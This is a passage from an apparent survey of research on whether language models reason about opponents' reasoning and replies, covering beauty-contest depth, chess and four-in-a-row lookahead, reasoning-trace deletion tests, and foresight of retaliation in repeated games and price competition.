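But the scoring accounts for much of the drop. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves from opponents that usually chose the best response but sometimes chose something else. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to an opponent that always chose the best response. The best answer to an opponent that sometimes deviates can be very different. By their formula, a level-1 opponent in the demand game demands 19 about 41 per cent of the time and nearly always demands less the rest of the time. Against that opponent,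 demanding 18, the answer scored as correct, would earn about 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 would earn about 10.5.

The same thing happens in the auction, where a level-1 opponent usually bids 1 but often bids more. The scoring counts a bid of 2 as correct, but a bid of 3 earns more on average. Models were within one level of the "correct" answer in 78 to 90 per cent of auction trials, as one would expect if they were allowing for the opponent's randomness.

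Zhang and Sarkar report low scores against the level-9 opponent, the deepest reasoner in the request game, but these scores are weak evidence that models cannot infer how deeply an opponent reasons. Models recognised this opponent almost perfectly, and they scored low because they requested 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Requesting 70 is the better choice on average. It always yields 70, while requesting 50 yields about 68 on average because the opponent requests 52 only about three-quarters of the time.

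Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether models wrote about the opponent's view of them, in statements such as "the opponent expects me to choose X". All four models were more accurate in trials with such a statement. Sonnet's accuracy was 40.3 per cent with one and 19.3 per cent without, and DeepSeek's was 21.4 per cent with one and 10.4 per cent without.

This correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the statements helped. The comparison pools games and histories of very different difficulty, and models may write more about the opponent's reasoning when its past moves show a clear pattern, which also makes the right answer easier to find. Sonnet wrote such statements in only 6 per cent of trials, far less often than the other three models, but its overall accuracy was higher. It works out at about 21 per cent, against 17 or 18 for the others.

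### How deep models go when they choose for themselves

In most contests, players aren't told how deeply their opponents reason, so an agent must decide when to stop. Kader and Lee had six models play the beauty contest 100 times each. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before answering, reasoned at least one or two levels deeper on average than standard models. OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned deeper than people typically do.

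Models often reason through fewer levels than they can. When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli let models choose their own depth in the beauty contest, o3, DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often settled on level 3, although many of the models could go much further when told to. In 21 per cent of o3's runs and 37 per cent of Claude's, the reasoning trace reached a deeper level than the final answer before returning to it. The models often returned to a shallower level when they considered who they were playing against.

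The level at which models played depended heavily on the opponent. Against people, o3 usually played at level 2, but against another language model it played the equilibrium. DeepSeek R1 played at level 2 against people, level 3 against a language model and the equilibrium against an expert. In some traces, R1 explained its choice of level 3 by saying that language models learn from human text, so they probably play about one level above people.

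*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) found the same tendency on a larger scale. Of 28 models, 21 guessed lower when the prompt said that the other players were AI models. Their median guess was 20 against people and 0 against AIs. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose median guess was 50 against every type of opponent. Kim treats the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but a model would make the same guesses if it simply believed that AIs reason more deeply than people. That belief is useful for choosing a level of reasoning, since a guess of 20 would have been close to the winning number in Nagel's group.

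Depth also seems to vary from game to game, though some of the variation comes from how researchers measure it. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated average depth from 30 choices per game. They put o1's depth at 4.7 in a competitive game and 0.1 in one that mixed shared and opposed interests. They found that o1 habitually picked the action whose worst possible outcome was least bad, which suits competitive games better than others. Longer reasoning did not help, since o1 and DeepSeek R1 wrote their shortest reasoning traces in the kinds of games where they did best.

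These estimates can be unreliable measures of how many levels a model reasons through. Jia and colleagues' example of a mixed game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which one action gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A model reasoning at any level from 1 upward would choose that action, so the choice cannot show whether it reasoned through one level or five. Their statistical method also assumes that deeper reasoners choose more consistently, so a model can get a high estimate just by giving the same answer every time.

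*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which success depends heavily on choosing the right level of reasoning. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, wins a state by sending more trips there than the opponent, and wins the match by taking more states. A naive player sends 11 trips to every state. A player who expects this can give up one state and send 12 trips to each of the other eight, but that plan is also easy to beat.

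More than 200 people entered, along with several popular language models. People took all the top ten places in the first tournament that included models, which means little because they far outnumbered the models. But people also did better when the organisers matched the number of model strategies to the number of human ones. Many of the models' strategies were simple templates. Deeper reasoning helped only players who stopped at the level needed against the other entrants. Those who fell short of that level or went beyond it had no clear advantage over naive players.

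### Keeping to one level over many rounds

When a game repeats, a player can learn how deeply the others reason and adjust its own play. Teo argues that models instead pick a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and stick to it. He tested Qwen 2.5 models, an older open family, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds of a *public goods game*. In each round, every player had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared pot, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing.

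People start by contributing about half their tokens, and in the data Teo used they cut their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round. Models of every size raised their contributions slightly on average. When Teo told the largest model how much the others contribute on average, it gave roughly half a token more for each extra token from them, but it didn't adjust in this way over the course of a game. At all but one of the randomness settings tested, it kept contributing its usual amount even when the prompt said which round was the last and there was no future cooperation left to protect.

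Teo's results show that the models behaved steadily, but not why. A model with a strong tendency to cooperate would also keep contributing, whatever it expected from the others. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more from the start than versions without that training.

In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi had four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model play five rounds of a beauty contest in which the target was half the average guess. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lowered their guesses from round to round, while the two smaller ones barely changed theirs. These results need not contradict Teo, because a player's guesses can fall even if it reasons only one level deep in every round, by always guessing half of the previous round's average.

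Larger models may also be better at taking the end of a game into account. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that ran 25 models through 38 games. When a game had a fixed end, these models stopped cooperating in the last round, unlike the Qwen models.

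## Whether models act on the replies they foresee

Thinking about an opponent's reply helps a player only if it affects the player's move. Language models often write about possible replies in their reasoning traces, so researchers can compare the replies a model mentions with the move it makes.

In turn-based zero-sum games with no hidden information, the standard way to use foreseen replies is *minimax backup*. This is backward induction with estimated values, since most games are too large to search to the end. The player imagines a tree of moves, estimates how good the position at the end of each line would be, and works backward from those estimates. A position where the player moves gets the highest value among the positions that can follow it, and one where the opponent moves gets the lowest, because the player assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player.

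Suppose a chess player's queen can take a pawn that is defended by another pawn. A pawn is usually worth 1 point and a queen 9.

| First move | Value right after the move | Value if the opponent can take the queen and does | Value if the opponent plays elsewhere | Backed-up value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | −8 | +1 | −8 |
| Queen stays back | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A player that looks one ply ahead takes the pawn, while one that chooses its move by the value of the position after the opponent's reply leaves it alone. But a player could also write "then the pawn takes my queen" and capture anyway, in which case its trace would show two plies of lookahead even though its choice reflected only one.

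### Turning reasoning traces into trees

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They used four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine grid and the first to line up four wins. It is less common online than chess, so models have had less of it to memorize. In a tournament of 27 models, every pair played four games. Proprietary models return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 traces from the 14 models that return their reasoning in full.

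GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves it considered. A person did the same for 140 traces, and the two trees matched exactly for 75 per cent of them. Most mismatches were small, and GPT-5 did not systematically miss the deeper moves.

The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies and a range of 1.00 to 3.48 across models. Earlier research estimated that people playing the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, with better players looking further. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the human estimate comes from fitting a statistical model to people's moves, not from anything they wrote.

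The models also rarely wrote about replies. The hand-transcribed trees contain 800 possible first moves but only 186 opponent replies, so at least three-quarters of the first moves had no reply attached.

Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at two effort settings, and it built larger trees and won more often at the higher one. The advantage seemed to come from considering more first moves, since depth did not predict win rate once Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth. But the effects of depth and breadth are hard to separate, because the two tended to rise together and there were only 14 entrants.

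### Which part of the tree predicts the move

Chen and colleagues then tested which rule best predicted a model's move from its tree. Every rule scored positions by counting pieces near the centre and lines that could still become four in a row. The "full-tree" rule used minimax backup, while the "myopic" rule scored only the positions immediately after the model's own move.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. Only the myopic rule was correct in 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule was correct in 512. In the earlier research on people, the rule with deeper search had predicted better.

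A third rule mixed the two, giving a weight of γ to the backed-up value and 1 − γ to the immediate one. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general way of scoring positions, γ was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. Those three weights are small, but large enough to affect the choice of move. In the chess example, the capture is worth (1 − γ) − 8γ, or 1 − 9γ, so a player with a γ of 0.12 would reject it.

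A player that follows the myopic rule can still anticipate some replies. If the opponent has three pieces in a line and the fourth cell is empty, the player can see the threat on the board and block it without separately imagining the opponent's next move. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats, relative to their own, won more often, and no other fitted weight significantly predicted win rate.

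The comparison may also be unfair to the full-tree rule. Most first moves had no reply in the tree, so the rule often compared one move's value after the opponent's reply with another move's value before any reply. A move could therefore score worse just because the trace included a reply to it. Chen and colleagues showed with simulated choices that their method could usually tell the two rules apart, but the models may follow some third rule.

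### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A more direct test is to remove some of the reasoning and see whether the move changes. Chen and colleagues did this with three models. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled each paragraph of a reasoning trace by its role, the first move it was about and how many plies ahead it went. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs and gave the edited trace back to the original model as its own finished reasoning, with almost no room to think further before answering.

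They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model could not repeat it. They first deleted the whole branch about the chosen move, then restored only the paragraphs that mentioned no move beyond the first ply, and then also restored the paragraphs about the opponent's replies. As a control, they did the same to the longest branch about a move the model had rejected. The table gives the percentage of moves that changed in each of the three models.

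| Edit to the trace | Chosen move's branch | Rejected move's branch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete final decision and whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Restore first-ply paragraphs | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Also restore paragraphs on replies | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1 per cent of moves. The reasoning about the chosen move clearly mattered, but restoring only its first-ply paragraphs brought back nearly all the original choices, and the text about replies had almost no further effect.

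However, the replies may still have influenced the model when it first wrote about them. A model might work through the opponent's replies and then write "so this move looks strong". That sentence mentions only the first move, so it could be among the restored paragraphs even though it reflects the deeper reasoning. The experiment shows that the model can do without the text about replies once it has the first-ply text, which may include such a verdict.

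The experiment also provides little evidence about moves that models rejected because of a foreseen reply. Deleting everything about such a move removes the reasons for playing it along with the reasons against it. A better test would be to delete only the damaging reply and check whether the model then chooses the move.

### When ignoring a forecast makes sense

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the shallow choices. Models may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or they may have learned to judge positions by obvious threats instead. They may also ignore deep forecasts because those forecasts are unreliable. If a model predicts each reply correctly 80 per cent of the time, a line with three replies is right only about half the time, and a wrong line could lead the model to abandon a good move.

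Models make many mistakes about chess positions, which lends this some support. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), language models wrote commentary on chess moves without access to an engine, a program that calculates strong moves. The share of individual claims that were wrong ranged from 10.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.5 per cent for the small Qwen3-8B. A model that misreads the current position will probably do worse on positions it has to imagine.

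But unreliability is a better reason to ignore the fifth ply than the second. The opponent in the chess example will almost certainly take the queen, and a player who ignores that reply loses eight points. A sensible player would act on forced replies and discount speculative ones. The mixed rule could not show whether models do this because it gave each model a single γ for all replies. Giving models the correct board after each imagined move would help separate the explanations. If they then relied more on deeper lines, bad forecasts were probably part of the problem.

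### Reasoning and moves in chess

Chess experiments also find gaps between what models write and what they play. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had models explain their moves in endgame puzzles, then removed the names of the moves and asked other models to guess them. Llama 3.3 70B guessed the move 4.7 per cent of the time when given only the board, 7.3 per cent with the edited explanation and 68.0 per cent with the original. The gain from the edited explanation could be due to chance. The explanations therefore contained little that indicated the move, apart from its name.

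Text unrelated to the position can still affect a model's choice. When Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B explanations from unrelated puzzles, the correct move became 16 to 18 percentage points less likely to rank among the model's top three choices in two of three prompt styles. The study used older models, and most of the text was explanation rather than the long reasoning that Chen and colleagues studied.

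The gap seems to depend partly on training. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chess, then applied reinforcement learning to both. One version first learned to name the best move, and its later reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose. The other first learned to write out the best line of play for four to six plies, with an estimate of the result. It played about as well, and its reasoning agreed with its moves. This shows that the mismatch is avoidable, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning determined the move.

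Writing out a search can also lead a model to a better move. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained to write minimax trees up to three levels deep. In one example, the version that wrote a tree found the only winning move, after the version that judged moves without a tree had preferred the wrong one.

### Strong moves without written lookahead

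A model can also find moves that normally require lookahead without writing out possible continuations. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a tiny language model (25 million parameters) only on chess positions and their best moves. It solved 74.5 per cent of puzzles that end in checkmate within one to three moves. Tang attributes this kind of success to pattern matching.

Some networks may look ahead internally, without writing it down. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined a chess network that is not a language model. The network's internal activity represented the opponent's threats of checkmate and plausible replies to the network's own moves. If language models do something similar, deleting text from their traces would not reveal it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the three models still made the same move in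 about 40 to 68 per cent of turns after everything they had written about it was deleted.

Training on minimax answers does not guarantee such an internal search. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to teach small language models the best moves in tic-tac-toe, which they computed by searching the whole game. The trained models chose a best move 27 to 76 per cent of the time. In the best model, the main patterns of internal activity reflected whose turn it was and how far the game had gone. The model's activity only weakly reflected whether the player needed to block or could force a win.

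Queen, a language model from Princeton that plays chess and explains its moves, is an extreme example of explanation being separate from judgement. It reads the board through a network taken from a chess engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for Queen, around grandmaster level. Without the engine's network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

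### What newer models can do

Recent models play chess much better than those of a year ago. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tests models on 100 newly generated positions, each with a single best move. It leaves out positions where the best move takes an undefended piece or trades a piece for a more valuable one, so counting immediate gains is not enough to solve the puzzles. In December 2025 the best model scored below 40 per cent. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64 per cent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The best two of five human players, one of them rated 2400, scored 75 per cent on samples of 20 puzzles that were slightly harder than average.

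These scores make it less likely that the newest models choose as crudely as the myopic rule suggests. But they don't show how much of the improvement comes from considering replies, because a model could also have learned to recognise more kinds of position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) found that familiarity strongly affected play in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. Models played best in common opening positions and worst when the researchers scattered the pieces at random. With little or no written reasoning, their moves in the scattered positions were about as good as random legal ones. Reasoning helped, but the relative gain per token was smaller in unfamiliar positions.

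Full games show a similar pattern. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each pair of leading models from early 2026 play 40 games of chess. The models played about equally well in the opening and diverged in the middle of the game. Lookahead should matter more there, but weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as games went on, so some of the difference came from losing track of the board. Success in chess did not carry over to poker, where players must judge hidden cards. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess but lost chips overall in poker, while GPT-5.2 came fourth in chess and won the poker.

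Models may be worse at seeing an opponent's threats than at pursuing their own. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 96 per cent on puzzles with a forced checkmate in two moves and 68 per cent on puzzles that call for a defensive move. Gemini 3 Pro scored 84 and 68 per cent. The defensive puzzles may be harder, but models also struggle to recognise bad moves, which are usually bad because of how the opponent can reply. On a scale where 100 means finding every bad move with no false alarms, GPT-5.4's commentary in *Hallucinations on the Board* scored 12.5 without an engine, and the best score was 40.9.

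The newest evidence on planning comes from games without an adversary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar turn-based puzzles, wrote them in its own shorthand and used that to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. These results and its near-equilibrium play in the generated betting games suggest that Astra takes the consequences of its moves into account. But outside researchers can't check this by deleting parts of its reasoning unless OpenAI gives them the full traces.

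## Whether models foresee retaliation in repeated games and price competition

In a board game, a damaging reply comes on the opponent's next move. When the same players meet over many rounds, a player who takes advantage of the other may face *retaliation* for the rest of the game. Retaliation is a harmful response meant to punish an earlier move.

Retaliating and foreseeing retaliation are different abilities. A player can retaliate just by remembering the opponent's last move, but foresight must change what the player does before the opponent has punished anything. For example, a shopkeeper who matches a rival's price cut is retaliating. If she instead keeps her price up because she expects the rival to match any cut, she has foreseen retaliation, though an observer would see only an unchanged price.

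### When the prospect of punishment is enough

Most experiments on whether models foresee retaliation use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's payoffs in a common version.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does, so two players who each choose their best response get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice because the opponent can punish a defection in later rounds. How much the punishment matters depends on δ, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. If the match continues after each round with a fixed probability, δ is that probability.

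Suppose the opponent plays *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the player defects and then defects forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

*Tit-for-tat* punishes more mildly. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. A player can therefore defect once, cooperate while tit-for-tat defects in response, and then resume mutual cooperation. This gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperating throughout is worthwhile only if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 2/3. At a δ of 0.6, a player should cooperate with grim trigger but exploit tit-for-tat.

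If both players know which round is last, neither can punish a defection in that round. Backward induction then removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and in every earlier round. But against tit-for-tat, the best plan in a match of known length is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

So a player that foresees retaliation should defect less when future payoffs count for more, as long as the change in δ crosses the threshold. It should also defect less against an opponent it knows will punish than against one it knows will not. A player that always cooperates or always defects may just be acting out of habit.

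### GPT-4 and the opponent that defected once

Early experiments found that models often retaliated but showed little sign of foresight. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), three older models rarely defected first, whatever the opponent was like. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten-round matches with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated at first and then defected in every remaining round. Changing the labels, the currency or the cover story made little difference, but GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt included a note that players sometimes make mistakes.

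GPT-4 also cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated. It scored 80 points when it could have scored 100, and it passed up the extra 2 points even in the tenth round, when no punishment could follow. But when Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected throughout, which is the best response to an opponent that never retaliates. Without that description, GPT-4 didn't test whether the cooperating program would retaliate.

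Newer models build retaliation into strategies they write in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote strategies for a repeated game under instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies always cooperated with one another but cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time with its aggressive ones. Claude 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated 99 per cent of the time with one another and 30 per cent of the time with its aggressive ones. A rule that copies the opponent's last move would produce the same pattern without any prediction of the opponent's moves.

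### Shortening the future

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied δ by changing the chance that a match would end after each round, which every prompt stated. In seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, language models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. They played against each other and against ten classic programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Agents that scored well gained copies in the next phase, and agents that scored badly lost them.

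The chance of ending was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, so δ was 0.90, 0.75 or 0.25. The first two values are above both thresholds, and the third is below both. The table shows how often the two main models cooperated.

| Chance that the match continues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's behaviour fits foresight well. Matches with a δ of 0.25 last 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of the moves in them are opening moves. Gemini was therefore defecting before its opponents had done anything to provoke it, in the one condition where the match would probably end before they could retaliate. In the longer matches, it kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation 99 per cent of the time at a δ of 0.90 and 98 per cent at 0.75.

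GPT-4o mini retaliated but did not adjust to how long a match was likely to last. After an opponent exploited it, it defected in the next round 85 per cent of the time at 0.90 and 82 per cent at 0.75. It cooperated most in the tournament with the shortest matches, where cooperation made least sense. It had disappeared from that tournament by the third of five phases, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16.

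In its stated reasons for a move in one of the shortest matches, Gemini calculated that the game would last four rounds on average. That would be correct if the chance of ending after each round were 25 per cent, but it was 75 per cent. Gemini then reasoned that defecting would spoil several rounds of cooperation, so it cooperated. This was the only time in the sample that it mentioned the length of the match in that tournament and still cooperated. Cooperating was the wrong move, but it would have been right if the game had been as long as Gemini expected, which suggests that its estimate of the future affected its choice.

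Another case shows how hard it is to forecast retaliation in detail. After six rounds of mutual cooperation at a δ of 0.75, Gemini considered defecting but decided against it because an opponent playing tit-for-tat would probably retaliate. The opponent was actually playing win-stay, lose-shift, which would have defected in the next round but returns to cooperating after a round of mutual defection. Defecting every time would therefore have earned Gemini 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, worth about 13.1 points from then on, compared with 12 for steady cooperation. Gemini predicted the first reply correctly but missed the best response. It had little way to tell which strategy it faced, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift all make the same moves as long as both sides cooperate.

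Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models choose their moves by reasoning. Their evidence is suggestive, but they ran each condition only once, with small models that are now old. Gemini may also have applied the textbook rule of defecting when a game is likely to end soon, without working out what its opponents would do.

### The last round

A known last round is a cleaner test, because the opponent's ability to punish disappears all at once. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models. Only some of the models stopped cooperating when the end arrived, although Teo summarises the benchmark as showing that models do so in general. The newest Google models cooperated until the last round and then always defected, as a player would if it cooperated only because it expected retaliation.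 Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, so something other than the threat of punishment must explain much of their cooperation.

Overall cooperation rates are much weaker evidence of foresight. They ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. If better foresight were the main cause, the companies' models should have become more alike as they improved. The differences probably come more from how each company trains its models.

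### Familiar names and changed payoffs

As with the beauty contest, models could be repeating well-known advice about the prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by changing either the names of the actions or the payoffs. It tested models up to Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 in 16-round matches.

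When the actions were called "stag" and "hare" but the payoffs stayed the same, the stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent. When the payoffs changed to those of a *stag hunt*, in which cooperating is the best response to a cooperator, many models cooperated more, though often only after several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 stayed cautious and often missed the higher payoff. These results are mixed, though Zhang and Sarkar cite the study as evidence that models stick to familiar strategies when the equilibrium changes.

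The study is also weaker evidence about retaliation than its design suggests. Its "tit-for-tat" program plays the best response to the model's last move instead of copying it, and in a prisoner's dilemma the best response is always to defect. A model that learned to defect against this program was right to do so, but it had no punishment to avoid, because the program would defect whatever the model did. In the stag hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so a model could also choose well there without considering retaliation.

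A small change to the payoffs would test foresight more directly. Take the version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a δ of 0.75, and an opponent the model knows is playing tit-for-tat. Cooperating is the best reply when δ is at least 2/3, so the model should cooperate. Raising the top payoff to 5.5 raises that threshold to about 0.83, and the model should then alternate between defecting and cooperating. Against grim trigger, the same change raises the threshold only to 0.56, so the model should still cooperate. The game would look almost the same in all these cases, and the model could not work out when to switch from general advice about the prisoner's dilemma.

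### One round against many

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played single and repeated rounds of four games in which players gain from cooperating but are tempted not to. In single rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time, and payoffs averaged 7 on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, the average rose to 59.

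Models that defect when they cannot be punished often cooperate when they can be, which is some of the best evidence that they take retaliation into account. In their written reasoning, they mostly justified cooperating by their own interest. When the game was repeated, they also often mentioned influencing the other player's later moves, but they rarely mentioned this when they could rely on mediators or contracts instead.

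In the study's repeated prisoner's dilemma, models cooperated about equally often whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90 per cent. This isn't evidence against foresight, because a player with perfect foresight would not have changed its behaviour either. With the payoffs in that experiment (3, 2, 1 and 0), cooperating against grim trigger or tit-for-tat gives a higher expected total payoff than defecting whenever the chance of another round is above 50 per cent, and all three values are well above that. To test for foresight this way, the experiment also needed a value below 50 per cent.

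The differences between the four games are harder to explain by careful calculation. For each game, the table shows how much players must value the future to sustain cooperation if a single defection ends it for good. It compares this with the share of the possible gain that the models achieved when the game was repeated.

| Game | δ needed for cooperation | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
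| Trust game | 0.63 | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 77% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.25 | 36% |
| Public goods game, three players | 0.50 | 33% |

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it also takes 2 points from the other. If both name 5, each gets 5. A player who names 4 instead gets 6 points that round, but both may fall to 2 afterwards. Because undercutting gains little and can be punished severely, cooperation should be easier to sustain than in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet the share of the possible gain that the models achieved was less than half their share in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a Qwen model often undercut the other player in the first round. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because it appears so often in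 their training text. The traveller's dilemma also has four actions, which gives players more ways to miscoordinate.

A player may defect in the first round because it expects the other to defect, which is reasonable given that expectation. Models did better when cooperation was secured by something other than retaliation. A mediator that would choose for any player who delegated to it raised payoffs to 70, and contracts that paid players for particular actions raised them to 80. In theory, retaliation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation. But retaliation requires each player to predict how the other will behave over many rounds, while a good contract makes cooperating the best choice whatever the other player does.

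Models did worst when they changed partners every round. Payoffs fell to 32 when models could see only each new partner's record, and to 23 when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, cooperation tended to fall as further rounds became more likely, whereas players with foresight would be expected to cooperate more.

### Will reasoning agents settle into an equilibrium?

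In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that models which learn about their opponents and respond sensibly will eventually play close to an equilibrium, with no special training. The argument builds on a theorem that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 for players who always choose an exact best response. Language models choose partly at random, so Kang instead assumes that an agent keeps a list of strategies the opponent might be using, updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and plays the best response to it. As evidence builds up, the agent becomes nearly certain of the true strategy and draws it almost every time, so its play comes close to a true best response.

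The proof requires the true strategy to be on the agent's list and the history of play to distinguish it from the others. The second requirement is hard to meet for retaliation, because two players who cooperate steadily learn nothing about how the other would punish a defection unless one of them defects by accident or as an experiment. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so agents could satisfy the theorem and never cooperate.

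Kang tested the idea with pairs of Qwen 3.5-27B agents that played each other for 200 rounds. One version of the agent chose its action directly, another first predicted the opponent's next move, and a third guessed the opponent's whole strategy and simulated 20 rounds ahead. In one experiment, Kang prompted each agent to expect a particular cooperative strategy from its opponent, including how the opponent would punish a defection.

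With these instructions, the version that simulated 20 rounds kept to the cooperative pattern in 92.5 to 98 per cent of late rounds across five games. The version that chose directly never did, and the one-step version did so only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated every time. In the experiment's payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, so a player that considered only the next round would have defected. This contradicts Kang's explanation that cooperation in that game can look like a good response even to a short-sighted player. The one-step agents must have either taken the punishment into account or followed the pattern because the prompt described it.

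In another game, a simple model of price competition, two sellers take turns running promotions, and if one promotes out of turn, the other responds with a two-round price war. In a single round, each seller's best response is to promote. The one-step agents never kept to taking turns, while the agents that looked 20 rounds ahead did so 94.8 per cent of the time. That fell to 71 per cent when they had to learn the payoffs from noisy results. The agents with more foresight gave buyers fewer promotions than the single-round equilibrium would have.

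### How fear of a price war keeps prices high

Price competition has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, except that the players' cooperation comes at their customers' expense. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £20. Every week 100 people buy one from the cheaper shop, splitting evenly between the two if the prices are equal, and nobody will pay more than £30.

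If both shops charge £30, each sells 50 kettles and makes £500 a week. A shop that cuts its price to £29 sells all 100 and makes £900 that week. If the rival responds with a price war that drives the price down to £20, neither makes a profit. Let δ be the value of £1 of next week's profit relative to £1 of this week's. If the war is permanent, keeping the price at £30 is worth £500/(1 − δ) and cutting it is worth £900, so keeping it is at least as profitable if δ is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. If the war lasts two weeks, δ must be at least about 0.52. Most businesses value next week's profit nearly as much as this week's, so neither condition is hard to meet.

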